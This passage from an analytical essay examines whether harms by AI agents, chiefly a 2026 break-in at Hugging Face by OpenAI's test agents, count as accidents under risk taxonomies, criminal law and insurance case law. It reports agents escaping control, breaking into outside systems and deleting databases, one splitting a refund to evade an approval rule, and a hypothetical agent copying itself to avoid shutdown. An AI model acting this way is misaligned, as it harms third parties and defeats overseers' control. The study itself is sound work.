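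Criminal law, by contrast, depends heavily on who acted. KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies, to imagine that a foreign state had deliberately carried out the same intrusion. He said people would probably call it "a dangerous act of cyber-espionage" and that indictments or sanctions would eventually follow.

### One event under every scheme

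The table applies each definition to the Hugging Face break-in, assuming the agents knew it was out of scope. Every entry except California's is an inference from the definition's wording.

| Scheme | How it would record the break-in | What decides the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident, possibly with structural causes | The developer didn't intend the behaviour |
| Grace | Misalignment, overlapping with accident | The agents wanted access and OpenAI didn't want them to have it |
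| *Proposal* | Accident | The creators didn't intend the result |
| International AI Safety Report | Malfunction | No person set out to do harm |
| Shah and colleagues | Misalignment | The agents knew that OpenAI didn't intend it |
| Slattery and colleagues | Entity "AI", intent "intentional", timing mostly "pre-deployment" | The agents expected to get in, and an unreleased model did most of the work |
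| OECD | Incident | An AI system led to actual harm |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Probably type 7.1 and "within purpose", with no field for the agents' intent | No person directed the attack, and OpenAI was running a hacking test |
| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Misalignment and not an accident | The agents realised what they were doing |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Accidental | Designers and users didn't intend the harm |
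| *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* | Unintended behaviour, if a hacking test counts as a benign instruction | The agents worked toward something their user didn't want |
| California's SB 53 | Not reportable | The harm fell below the threshold |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident only if the harm was grave enough | The severity of the result |

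## If the developer foresaw the risk, was it still an accident?

Almost none of these schemes record whether the developer foresaw the harm. OpenAI didn't want its agents to break into Hugging Face, but it was testing their hacking skill with its usual filters against cyberattacks switched off. Someone who thinks OpenAI should have expected the attack can therefore object to the word "accident" without having any view about what the agents intended.

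### Degrees of fault

Criminal lawyers have names for the states of mind between wanting a harm and being innocently surprised by it. Many US states have drawn on the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Under the code, a person causes a result knowingly if they are aware that it is "practically certain" to follow from their conduct, and recklessly if they consciously disregard a "substantial and unjustifiable" risk of it. (Recklessness here refers to the developer's state of mind, not to the label that Anthropic gave its models.) *The Essence of Culpability* summarises negligence as being unreasonably unaware of such a risk. The code treats knowledge as the worst of the three, followed by recklessness and then negligence.

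Suppose a developer tests a hacking agent on a machine that may have a path to the internet. If the staff know that the path is open and that the agent always uses any such path it finds, they cause the resulting break-in knowingly. If they suspect that the path is open and start anyway to meet a deadline, they are reckless. If they didn't check, though any competent team would have, they are negligent. Nobody wanted the break-in in any of these cases.

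Recklessness requires a risk to be unjustifiable as well as large. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* reproduces the code drafter's explanation that people can create even substantial risks without recklessness if they have a proper purpose. A surgeon, for example, may perform a very dangerous operation on a patient who has no safer option. A developer could likewise argue that it has to measure an agent's hacking skill to protect the public. That might justify the test, but not poor isolation, which adds nothing to the measurement.

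German law draws the line differently. Under a doctrine called dolus eventualis, someone who recognises a real possibility of harm and accepts it has acted intentionally, while someone who recognises it but seriously trusts that the harm won't happen is only negligent. In 2020, Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld a murder conviction against a man who had killed another motorist during an illegal street race in Berlin, although he was trying to win the race. The table compares the two systems, assuming that the risk was unjustified.

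| The developer's state of mind | American category | German category |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the harm | Purpose | Intent |
| Is practically certain of the harm | Knowledge | Intent |
| Sees a serious risk and accepts the harm if it comes | Recklessness | Intent (dolus eventualis) |
| Sees a serious risk but trusts that all will go well | Recklessness | Conscious negligence |
| Doesn't see the risk but should have | Negligence | Negligence |

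This could matter for a standard that covers only "unintentional" harm. If "unintentional" means that nobody aimed at the harm, the standard covers any harm a reckless developer causes. A reader trained in German law might exclude some of that harm. The committees that write engineering standards probably weren't thinking of either legal system, but a company's lawyers might be.

### Does the word "accident" hide fault?

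The AI researcher David Krueger thinks that harm from a known risk is not an accident. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he objected that these two categories leave out the most likely route to an AI catastrophe. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, such as human extinction.) He expected companies to deploy AI recklessly or negligently, because most people will accept some risk to the world in exchange for a large personal benefit. "Misuse" doesn't describe this, since almost nobody wants to destroy the world. But he argued that "accident" absolves people who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did. In the discussion below the post, he wrote that "a known side-effect is not an accident."

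Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that people are often blamed for accidents. A driver who closes their eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and crashes into a store has had an accident, and it is their fault. President Carter's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant that partly melted down in 1979, assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes also needed a word for an AI system doing what its makers never wanted, because in his experience newcomers who hear that AI might kill everyone assume that somebody will order it to.

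Rohin Shah, lead author on Google DeepMind's four-way grouping of risks, thought "accident" ascribes blame when a company has released a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To Shah, "structural" sounds much more like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point but saw a drawback. If people blame the developer, they may conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and may overlook the incentives that will keep pushing developers to be less careful.

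Byrnes and Shah seem right about engineers, who regularly use "accident" for events that were somebody's fault. Outside engineering, the evidence is more mixed. Another participant, Olivier Coutu, pointed out that road-safety specialists are giving up the word because it suggests nobody is to blame for a crash. Byrnes eventually acknowledged that people in different fields or regions might understand the word differently.

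Krueger and Byrnes disagreed less than it first appeared. Krueger clarified that he mainly objected to treating accident and misuse as the only two options, and Byrnes agreed. In Byrnes' example, two countries use AI to fight a war and everybody dies in the crossfire. The AI systems did what their makers asked, so the deaths weren't an accident in his sense, and neither country was necessarily misusing the systems.

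Replacing "accident" with "recklessness" might also backfire. Rob Bensinger, another commenter, predicted that researchers who heard about "recklessness risk" would think that they don't feel reckless at work and conclude that they were not responsible for the risk.

### The crash in Tempe

The same dispute arose over the self-driving Uber that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, by Clarke and Whittlestone, used the crash as an example of an accident with structural causes. Like Zwetsloot and Dafoe, it cited the car's disabled emergency brake. A commenter replied that the engineers must have realised that disabling the brake would probably make the car less safe. The commenter preferred a legal scale that runs from intent down to "accident", meaning harm that nobody could have been expected to foresee. Clarke then made the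 weaker claim that the crash "can partly be described as an accident".

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of jaywalking.

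With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. By design, it then delayed braking for one second so that a false alarm could clear or the human operator could take over, but the operator was streaming a video on her phone.

The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency brake, which Uber had turned off. The NTSB attributes this to possible radar interference, not to the fear of looking bad that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described. Volvo's simulations suggested that its brake might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its own radars and left Volvo's brake on, so a technical solution was available.

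Uber foresaw some of the risks behind the crash better than others. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators had occasionally met pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and Uber trained its operators for this. The company therefore knew about a hazard that its software couldn't handle, and the NTSB concluded that it had not adequately managed an "anticipated safety risk". But the NTSB also found that Uber had failed to adequately *recognise* the risk of automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely looked at the camera footage of the operators.

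In criminal law terms, Uber's handling of jaywalkers looks closer to recklessness, and its handling of inattentive operators closer to negligence. The NTSB doesn't assign fault, so it used neither term. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and traced several contributing factors to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". According to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019), the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions". The NTSB still published its findings as a "Highway Accident Report".

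### Risks that engineers foresee as a rate

Engineers have good reason to call harm an accident even when they foresaw it. In a comment on Krueger's post, Erich Grunewald observed that everyone in aviation knows some planes will crash, and that manufacturers usually take the risk very seriously. Each crash is still an accident. If foresight ruled out accidents, the engineers who studied a risk most carefully would have the fewest accidents by definition, no matter how many planes crashed.

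Aviation engineers foresee a rate of failure. Regulators generally require that any failure that could destroy an airliner happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. At that rate, the expected number of failures in a fleet that flies 50 million hours is 50,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000, or 0.05, so there is about a 5% chance of at least one. If one happens, the manufacturer can truthfully say both that it had considered the possibility and that it didn't expect the event.

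Suppose an AI agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking into an outside system on each run, and its developer plans 10,000 runs. The expected number of break-ins is ten, and the chance of having none is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. The developer can be practically certain that some runs will go wrong, even though it can't tell which ones.

The published figures fall above and below the one in this example. Britain's AI Security Institute counted any unsanctioned action and found such actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 820 in 10,000. Anthropic counted only break-ins, and its first search found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about 0.2 in 10,000. A developer might therefore expect hundreds of incidents in 10,000 runs or probably none, depending on the model, the test and the definition.

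We shouldn't decide whether break-ins are accidents by asking if the developer expected at least one, because the expected number depends on how we group the runs. If the developer divides its 10,000 runs into 100 batches, it expects only 0.1 break-ins per batch and can describe each one as a surprise. The same test would also stop airliner crashes from counting as accidents. If an airliner has 100 different failures that could each destroy it, and each happens on average once in a billion hours, the manufacturer should expect five crashes in 50 million hours. Carmakers know that people will die in their cars next year, and most people would still call many of those crashes accidents.

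The *Model Penal Code* has a similar ambiguity. A person acts knowingly if they are aware that their "conduct" is practically certain to cause the result, but the conduct could be a single run or the whole series of runs. If it always meant the whole series, a company that built a long tunnel, knowing from past projects that a worker would probably die, would come close to killing someone knowingly. Few people would accept that conclusion if the tunnel was worth building and the company took proper precautions.

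A better approach is to judge the event and the rate separately. Each break-in can be an accident, because the developer didn't want it and couldn't tell when it would come. The rate isn't an accident, because the developer chose to accept it, and that choice may have been reasonable, negligent or reckless. An individual break-in stops being an accident in Krueger's sense only once the developer is practically certain of that one, for instance if staff watch an agent log in to a stranger's server and let it continue. (Under Leveson's definition it is an accident even then, since it remains undesired. Insurers, who have their own rules about losses that a policyholder expected, might disagree.)

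What a developer foresees also changes as the runs go on. Suppose it sincerely believed that the chance of a break-in was one in a million per run. Over 10,000 runs it would expect 0.01 break-ins, and the chance of three or more would be about 1 in 6 million. After the third break-in, the developer can't reasonably keep believing its estimate. Carrying on unchanged at that point is reckless, even though the first break-in may have been a complete surprise. Investigators can often establish what the developer knew from dated records of who received which warning, which is easier than working out what anyone was thinking.

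### How warnings come to seem normal

People inside an organisation often don't revise their estimates this way. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Rubber seals in the booster rockets had failed in the cold. Engineers had seen erosion of these seals on earlier flights and had documented it openly, but because those flights came back safely, the damage gradually came to seem acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance: a practice that breaks a safety norm becomes normal because it keeps not causing a disaster. (The deviance here is the organisation's, whereas Lemieux and Abouzeid used the word for rule-breaking by AI agents.)

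Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies risk the same drift. They contrast Vaughan's account with the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers break a safety rule when they judge that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The people who approved the *Challenger* launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe, and they had made no such calculation.

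Fault is harder to assign when an organisation has normalised a risk, because recklessness requires someone to disregard the risk consciously, and there may be nobody who does. An outsider with all the records might have predicted the disaster, but if none of the people involved did, they were at worst negligent. Krueger describes people trading a risk to the world for personal benefit, which is closer to the amoral calculator, although he also mentions rationalisation and oversight. Bensinger's researcher, who doesn't feel reckless, may be reporting their own state of mind accurately.

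A record without disasters is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A car with a 1 in 17,000 chance of killing someone on each trip would be too dangerous to license. But if Uber's cars had been that dangerous on the Tempe route, they would still have had about a 5% chance of making 50,000 trips without a death.

Barkett and colleagues describe four mechanisms behind this drift and find signs of each at AI companies:

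- Production pressure: competition shifts the burden of proof, so that people who urge caution have to show that a release is dangerous.
- False assurance from past success: a model passes its tests and causes no disaster, and the company takes this as evidence that both the model and the tests are sound.
- Structural secrecy: safety teams and executives work in different parts of the company, and a warning may never reach anyone who can act on it.
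- Weakening oversight: AI companies write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies, much as Boeing's employees did certification work on the 737 MAX for the US regulator.

The evidence that this is already happening is thin, and Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof". When safety researchers resign or a company rewrites its safety policy, the company may be drifting or learning. Barkett and colleagues propose checking whether its policy changes follow new information about safety, which would suggest learning, or competitors' moves, which would suggest drift. They haven't yet run this test. They also chose three of the best-documented disasters in recent history, so their cases show how drift can lead to disaster but not how often it does.

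Their most useful recommendation is that a company should move a model to each new stage only when it has positive evidence that this is safe, and that someone who doesn't report to the people who want the release should be able to stop it. A developer that followed this rule in testing would have to justify the next thousand runs after a break-in, instead of continuing until somebody objected.

Unlike NASA, AI companies have warned the public about their own technology for years. This may make them more careful, but it also makes it hard for them to claim they didn't foresee the danger.

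### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made that argument when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* points out that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. It rejects talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta also calls the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

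Bonta accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. He doesn't say the company knew the attack would happen, so even if he is right on every point, the attack could still be an accident in the same sense as the Tempe crash. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Bonta alleges that in the preceding weeks the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. Ignoring those signs would suggest recklessness, which is a more serious fault than the negligence suggested by missing them.

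According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Bonta as calling the July attack "only one of 80 known incidents". We can't calculate a rate without the number of runs. Eighty losses of control would take about 80,000 runs at a rate of one per 1,000, and nearly four million at the rate in Anthropic's first search.

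When OpenAI learned of the incidents probably matters more than how often they happened. If staff knew about dozens of them before July, the company had ample warning and continued anyway. If the company found most of them afterwards by searching its records, they are better evidence of poor monitoring. Bonta says OpenAI has refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knows of, and has answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

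The Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. His first point doesn't help OpenAI on foreseeability, because if every major lab has identified the problem, it was probably foreseeable, at least by the time the others had found it.

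The reply is more useful to OpenAI as a defence against negligence, because it suggests the company was no more careless than its competitors. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, notes that evaluators such as METR have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on prompts to restrain them. But Barkett and colleagues warn that where no mature standard exists, whatever the industry does becomes the standard. If a whole industry normalises a risk, each company in it will look reasonable beside the others.

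Irreplaceable Education Fund, joined by three other organisations, filed another lawsuit that month. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies as well as OpenAI. It cites reports that several developers were investigating thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar losses of control. The examples include an agent that got into an Australian government healthcare database and another that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

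Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. In a newsletter on 22 November, he wrote that the company had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). That phrase comes closer to accusing OpenAI of recklessness than "ignored or missed" did. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on his claims.

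## Whose viewpoint decides whether something was an accident?

A company that owes money for harm it caused will usually ask its insurer to pay, and the insurer may reply that the harm wasn't an accident. Courts have settled such disputes for over a century, including many in which someone else did the harm on purpose and the policyholder never wanted it. A developer whose AI agent breaks into another company is in much the same position as that policyholder. Under the viewpoint rule, courts pick one party, usually the policyholder, and ask whether the event was an accident from that party's standpoint.

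### What liability insurance covers

Liability insurance pays when the policyholder (the "insured") owes compensation to somebody else. A typical business policy covers injury or damage that results from an "occurrence", which it defines as "an accident". Many policies also exclude injury "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured". The insurer normally must also pay for the insured's legal defence if the claim might fall within the policy. Some of the leading cases concern only this duty to defend, so they decide that an event *could* be an accident, not that it was one.

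Insurers exclude harm that the insured intends because a policy that paid for it would let people injure their enemies at the insurer's expense. California's Insurance Code likewise frees an insurer from paying for the insured's own wilful acts. This is much less of a worry when a stranger intends the harm, because the insured doesn't choose when it happens.

### The victim's viewpoint

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, took the victim's viewpoint in Trim Joint District School Board v Kelly (1914). Pupils at an Irish industrial school had attacked and killed an assistant master. The law at the time compensated workers, or their families, for injury by "accident" at work. By four votes to three, the judges held that the master's death was an accident because he had neither expected nor intended it, even though the pupils had planned the attack.

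That viewpoint suits a law meant to protect workers but fits liability insurance badly, as the Supreme Court of California's *Delgado v. Interinsurance Exchange* (2009) explains. Craig Reid had hit and kicked 17-year-old Jonathan Delgado, who sued him for deliberate assault and for negligently believing that he had to defend himself. Delgado then dropped the assault claim, and the two settled, agreeing that Reid had made a negligent mistake and owed $150,000. Reid paid $25,000 and transferred to Delgado his claims against his own insurer, whose policy covered up to $100,000.

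Delgado argued that the beating was an accident because he, the victim, hadn't expected it. The court replied that arson, robbery and premeditated murder would then be accidents too. A liability policy is a contract between the insurer and the insured, so the court read "accident" from the insured's viewpoint. Reid, the insured, had hit Delgado on purpose, so the beating was not an accident.

The victim's viewpoint does count when the victim is also the insured. In February 2002, Ronald Popadich drove into pedestrians in Manhattan, killing Neil Spicehandler, and he pleaded guilty to murder. Spicehandler's estate claimed under a car insurance policy that covered him, including against uninsured drivers. In *State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co. v Langan* (2011), a majority of the New York Court of Appeals held that the murder was an accident under that policy.

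Two judges dissented in part. They agreed that the event was an accident from Spicehandler's viewpoint, but they thought that cover against uninsured drivers should only put victims in the position they would be in if the driver had been insured. Popadich's insurer would have refused to pay for a deliberate killing, so the dissenters would have used Popadich's viewpoint for that part of the policy. Judges can therefore accept the viewpoint rule and still disagree about whose viewpoint applies to a particular clause.

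The New York Appellate Digest summarises a case about a later crash, which a driver named Demoliere caused deliberately and which killed another driver. On the same facts, the court held that the crash was not an accident under Demoliere's policy but was an accident under the dead driver's policy.

### Harm by strangers and employees

An AI developer is more like an insured party whom the victim blames for failing to prevent harm that a third person intended. In *Agoado Corp. v. Intl. Ins* (2000), an unknown attacker had murdered a tenant in the building, and the tenant's estate sued the insured landlords for poor security. The New York Court of Appeals held that the murder was an accident because it was "unexpected, unusual and unforeseen" from the landlords' point of view.

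The court distinguished an earlier case, Mount Vernon, in which the policy expressly excluded assault and battery. That exclusion applied "whether or not committed by or at the direction of the insured", so it didn't matter whose viewpoint the court took. An insurer can therefore avoid the viewpoint rule by writing a clear enough exclusion.

Four years later, the same court considered an employee's act in *RJC Realty Holding Corp. v Republic Franklin Ins. Co* (2004). A customer alleged that a spa's masseur had sexually assaulted her, and she and her husband sued the spa for careless hiring and supervision. A lower court ruled for the insurer because the masseur's act was intentional. The Court of Appeals reversed. To decide whether the masseur's intention should count as the spa's, it used the test for when employers are liable for their employees' wrongs. Under that test, an employer may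 be liable even for a deliberate wrong if the employee was acting within the job and the wrong was generally foreseeable and a natural incident of the work. The masseur had abandoned his duties for "solely personal motives", so his intention did not count as the spa's, and the assault was an accident from the spa's viewpoint.

In England, the Court of Appeal reached a similar result in Hawley v Luminar Leisure (2006). A nightclub doorman punched a customer and left him with brain damage. A security firm employed the doorman, and its policy covered "accidental" injury. The court held that the injury was accidental from the firm's viewpoint because the doorman's state of mind was not the company's. It also held that the nightclub, which controlled his work, had to answer for the punch as if it were his employer. (The same division could matter when one company builds an AI agent and another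 directs it.)

California took longer to settle the question. In *Liberty Surplus Ins. Corp. v. Ledesma & Meyer Construction Co., Inc* (2018), a construction firm had assigned an employee to a project at a middle school, and a 13-year-old pupil alleged that he had sexually abused her. She sued the firm for negligently hiring, retaining and supervising him. A federal district court decided that the abuse wasn't an accident under the firm's insurance policy, because the firm's decisions were "too attenuated" from the injury. A federal appeals court then asked the Supreme Court of California what state law required.

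The court held that the abuse could be an accident. The girl accused the firm itself of careless hiring, a separate wrong from the employee's, and under California law careless hiring can be a substantial factor in an employee's crime. The firm had hired the man deliberately, but from its viewpoint the abuse that followed could still be an "unexpected, independent, and unforeseen happening". The court observed that if an accident couldn't include deliberate conduct, as the insurer argued, employers would have no cover for careless hiring whenever an employee acted on purpose.

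Justice Liu agreed with the result but thought the majority had identified the wrong event as the accident. The majority had repeated Delgado's statement that "accident" refers to the insured's conduct, but Liu saw nothing accidental about hiring or keeping an employee. In Liu's view, the accident was the abuse itself, as seen by the firm. An investigator of an AI break-in faces a similar choice between the developer's deliberate decision to run the test and what the agent then did.

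Some courts have decided such cases the other way. The *Liberty Surplus* court rejected two federal decisions, one about a taxi company whose driver molested a child and another about a daycare operator whose husband did. The judges in those cases had looked only at the event that directly caused the injury and treated the earlier negligence as a mere potential for harm. Gordon Rees' *L.A. Checker Cab Cooperative, Inc. v. First Specialty Insurance Co* describes another taxi case, which a California appeals court decided shortly after *Delgado*. A driver had shot somebody in what he believed was self-defence. The court denied the cab company cover because the driver had meant to shoot, so it took the driver's viewpoint even though the company was making the claim. The *Liberty Surplus* court didn't discuss this case, but its reasoning would probably help a cab company accused of hiring a dangerous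 driver.

An event can fit New York's phrase "unexpected, unusual and unforeseen" even if someone could have foreseen it. A policy limited to unforeseeable events would hardly ever pay for negligence, because a landlord is negligent only if a careful landlord would have seen the danger. California's court says that "accident" includes negligence. So even if the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable", as California's attorney general claims, that alone wouldn't stop it from being an accident in an insurance case.

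A developer that kept running the same test after several break-ins would have a weaker insurance claim, because its insurer could argue that the developer expected the next one. But a taxi company also expects a few collisions every year and can still insure against them.

### A deliberate act under a mistaken belief

Delgado also argued that the beating was an accident even from Reid's viewpoint, because Reid had wrongly believed that he was in danger. The Supreme Court of California rejected this too. A deliberate act stays deliberate whatever the reason for it, and an event isn't an accident when the actor intended the act, the way it was done and its result. Other California courts had said the same about a landlord who wrongly thought an eviction was lawful, a person who took property after misunderstanding their legal rights, and men who claimed they had believed a victim consented.

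The court would still call a collision an accident if a driver sped on purpose but didn't mean to hit the other car. The driver's mistake seems to differ from Reid's because the driver was wrong about what would happen, whereas Reid knew what he was doing to Delgado and was wrong about whether he was justified.

Justice Liu doubted that this line is drawn in the right place. One decision he criticized was *Merced*, in which an appeals court considered a man's claim that he honestly believed his victim had consented. If the court had accepted that claim, Liu wrote in *Liberty Surplus*, the lack of consent would have been a "matter of fortuity" from the man's viewpoint, and the injury could have been an accident. Liu suspected that the court simply hadn't believed the man. He also thought events before the act can matter. In one of his examples, a bar's customer trips with his arms stretched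 out, and an employee mistakes this for a punch and hits him. The majority didn't decide whether *Merced* was right.

The dispute matters for an agent like Claude Opus 4.7, which broke into a real company that it apparently believed was a willing participant. If the law treated the agent's acts and beliefs as Anthropic's own, the break-in would resemble the cases about consent. It would not be an accident under *Delgado*, however sincere the belief, but it could be one under Liu's view.

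Anthropic could reply that its own belief is the one that matters. Its staff thought they were running a test without internet access against a company that didn't exist. They were wrong about whether anyone would be affected, which makes them more like the speeding driver than like Reid. An insurer might answer that Anthropic ordered an attack, got one, and was mistaken only about its right to attack that target. I suspect most courts would prefer Anthropic's description, because nobody there knew there was a real victim.

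### An AI agent as employee, stranger or tool

No case in this line involves an AI agent, so a court would have to reason by analogy. The three available analogies give different answers.

An agent is like an employee in that a company gives it tasks and supervises it. Under *RJC Realty*, its intention would count as the company's if it was doing its job, even if it did the job badly. The agent that split a $90 refund to avoid an approval rule was closing complaints, as its operator had told it to, and had no personal motive like the masseur's. A New York court that accepted the analogy might attribute the agent's intention to the company, and then the harm would not be an accident. An agent that copied itself to another company's servers to avoid a shutdown would look more like the masseur, and the harm would be an accident.

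This result is uncomfortable because the developer has a better excuse the further the agent strays from its task. It could give companies another reason to call their agents "rogue", the word Nguyen and colleagues objected to.

In California, the employee analogy favours the developer more. In *Liberty Surplus*, the court didn't ask whether the employee had acted within his job, because the claim was based on the firm's own negligence. A victim who accused a developer of careless training or supervision would be making a similar claim, and the break-in could be an accident even if the agent was pursuing its assigned task.

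If the agent is like an independent stranger, *Agoado* applies, and the break-in is an accident as long as the developer neither expected nor intended it. But a developer trains its agent and sets it to work, while the landlords had no part in forming the murderer's aims. The analogy fits a company that an agent attacks much better. If an outside agent steals customer records from a hosting company and the customers sue the host for poor security, the agent is as much a stranger to the host as the murderer was to the landlords.

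If the agent is the developer's own tool, only the developer's intention matters. *Liberty Surplus* discusses two older California cases about products. In one, insurance covered a supplier for aluminium doors that failed unexpectedly after installation. In the other, a saw cut lumber to the wrong size. The saw manufacturer's insurance covered the boards that the saw cut too narrow, but not those that the customer deliberately cut too wide to compensate.

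So a tool that surprises its owner can cause an accident. It is harder to call the harm an accident when the tool works as its owner intended. If a developer rewards an agent for finishing tasks by any means, and the agent then does so, the developer may struggle to point to an unexpected event between its own deliberate act and the harm. The developer could still say that it never expected the agent to use this particular method.

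| Analogy | Whose intention counts | Closest case | Is the break-in an accident for the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee, in New York | The developer's, and the agent's if it was doing its job | *RJC Realty* | Probably not, if the agent was pursuing its assigned task |
| Employee, in California | The developer's, if the claim rests on its own negligence | *Liberty Surplus* | Probably |
| Independent stranger | The developer's | *Agoado* | Yes, unless the developer expected it |
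| The developer's tool | The developer's | The speeding driver in *Delgado* | Probably, if the agent did something unexpected |

The facts of the break-in are the same in every row. The answer depends on whether the law recognises the agent as having intentions and, if so, whether those intentions count as the developer's. A court could treat the agent as a tool to avoid the argument about machine minds, but it would then also be deciding who pays for the damage.

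### How insurers responded to the break-ins

A general liability policy might not cover an AI break-in, whichever viewpoint a court took, because such policies mainly cover bodily injury and property damage, and data theft may be neither. Companies usually insure against hacking with a cyber policy. Most cyber policies cover specific security events, such as unauthorised access to a network, so disputes are more about whether there was an attack than whether it was an accident.

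Insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing the wording of their cyber policies in August 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had attacked other companies, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). One open question was whether an autonomous AI system fits the usual definition of an attacker.

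This may not matter much to a company in Hugging Face's position, because the access was unauthorised whether a person or a program obtained it. It matters more to a company whose own agent causes the loss. Karthik Ramakrishnan, the chief executive of Armilla AI, which sells AI insurance, told reporters that the harder cases have "no conventional attacker" and perhaps no unauthorised use of credentials. In one hypothetical case, a company lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws, and the agent exploits a flaw and exposes sensitive data. The refund agent is similar because it had permission to issue refunds.

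*When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted production databases at PocketOS Software in April 2026. If a policy pays only after an attack, a company in this position would have to argue that the agent was an attacker, which is an odd claim about software the company may have been using on purpose.

Claims Journal reported that most cyber insurers were clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI rather than adding exclusions. QBE's global head of cyber, Serene Davis, said that the company treats AI as a "risk amplifier" and that its cyber policies still cover losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. In September, Beazley amended its existing cyber cover with a "clarifying endorsement" that expressly addresses AI-related events (Insurance Age, *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related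 cyber threats with new endorsement*, 2026). *You can't really separate them* (Snape, 2026) reports that an executive at the insurer HSB argued in October for keeping AI-powered attacks within cyber policies.

These changes help most when an agent's behaviour ends in something that already looks like a hack. They may not help when an agent causes a loss by using access that its owner gave it. Some insurers were also discussing exclusions. One would exclude losses that a single AI model causes at many companies at once, which could ruin an insurer that had assumed its customers' losses were independent. Another concerns an agent that makes a costly decision while "acting as designed", which some insurers may not count as a cyber event. This exclusion repeats the tool analogy and has the same difficulty with a tool that works.

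Exclusions had appeared in other kinds of policy before the break-ins. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, reports that a standard form issued in January 2026 by the Insurance Services Office (not the ISO that publishes ISO 26262) lets US insurers write general liability policies that exclude injury and damage from generative AI. Insurers that cover professional mistakes had also moved from not mentioning AI to expressly including it or absolutely excluding it.

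An exclusion like this could work for AI as the assault exclusion did in *Mount Vernon*. If a policy excludes any injury from generative AI, it doesn't matter whether the developer expected the injury or what the agent intended. But courts read exclusions narrowly. The spa's policy in *RJC Realty* excluded injury "arising out of" body massage, and the court took this to mean injuries such as bruises from the massage itself, not an assault during one. A break-in by an agent seems to arise from AI much more directly than the assault arose from the massage, so a developer probably couldn't rely on a similar argument.

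Many policies were still unclear on this point. A report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which certifies and insures AI agents, found that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may fall under conventional policies not designed for agents, according to Rosanes. Much of this cover is "silent", meaning that the policy neither includes nor excludes the risk. AXA XL, a large insurer, acknowledged in September that AI losses "may not fall neatly into one category of risk" (Hinton, 2026, *One AI Failure, Four Policies*). It listed four scenarios: a payment fraud using deepfakes, an AI-related data breach, a defective output that harms a third party, and an outage at an AI provider. None specifically involves an agent attacking a stranger, although such an attack could count as a data breach.

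Erin Kenneally, who founded a company to help insurers price AI risk, believes insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). Cyber insurers seemed to tell reporters the opposite in August, but both could be right if cyber policies were becoming clearer while general and professional policies were becoming narrower. Kenneally and the underwriting company both sell to people who worry about gaps in their cover, so their estimates deserve some caution.

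### What safety engineers can borrow

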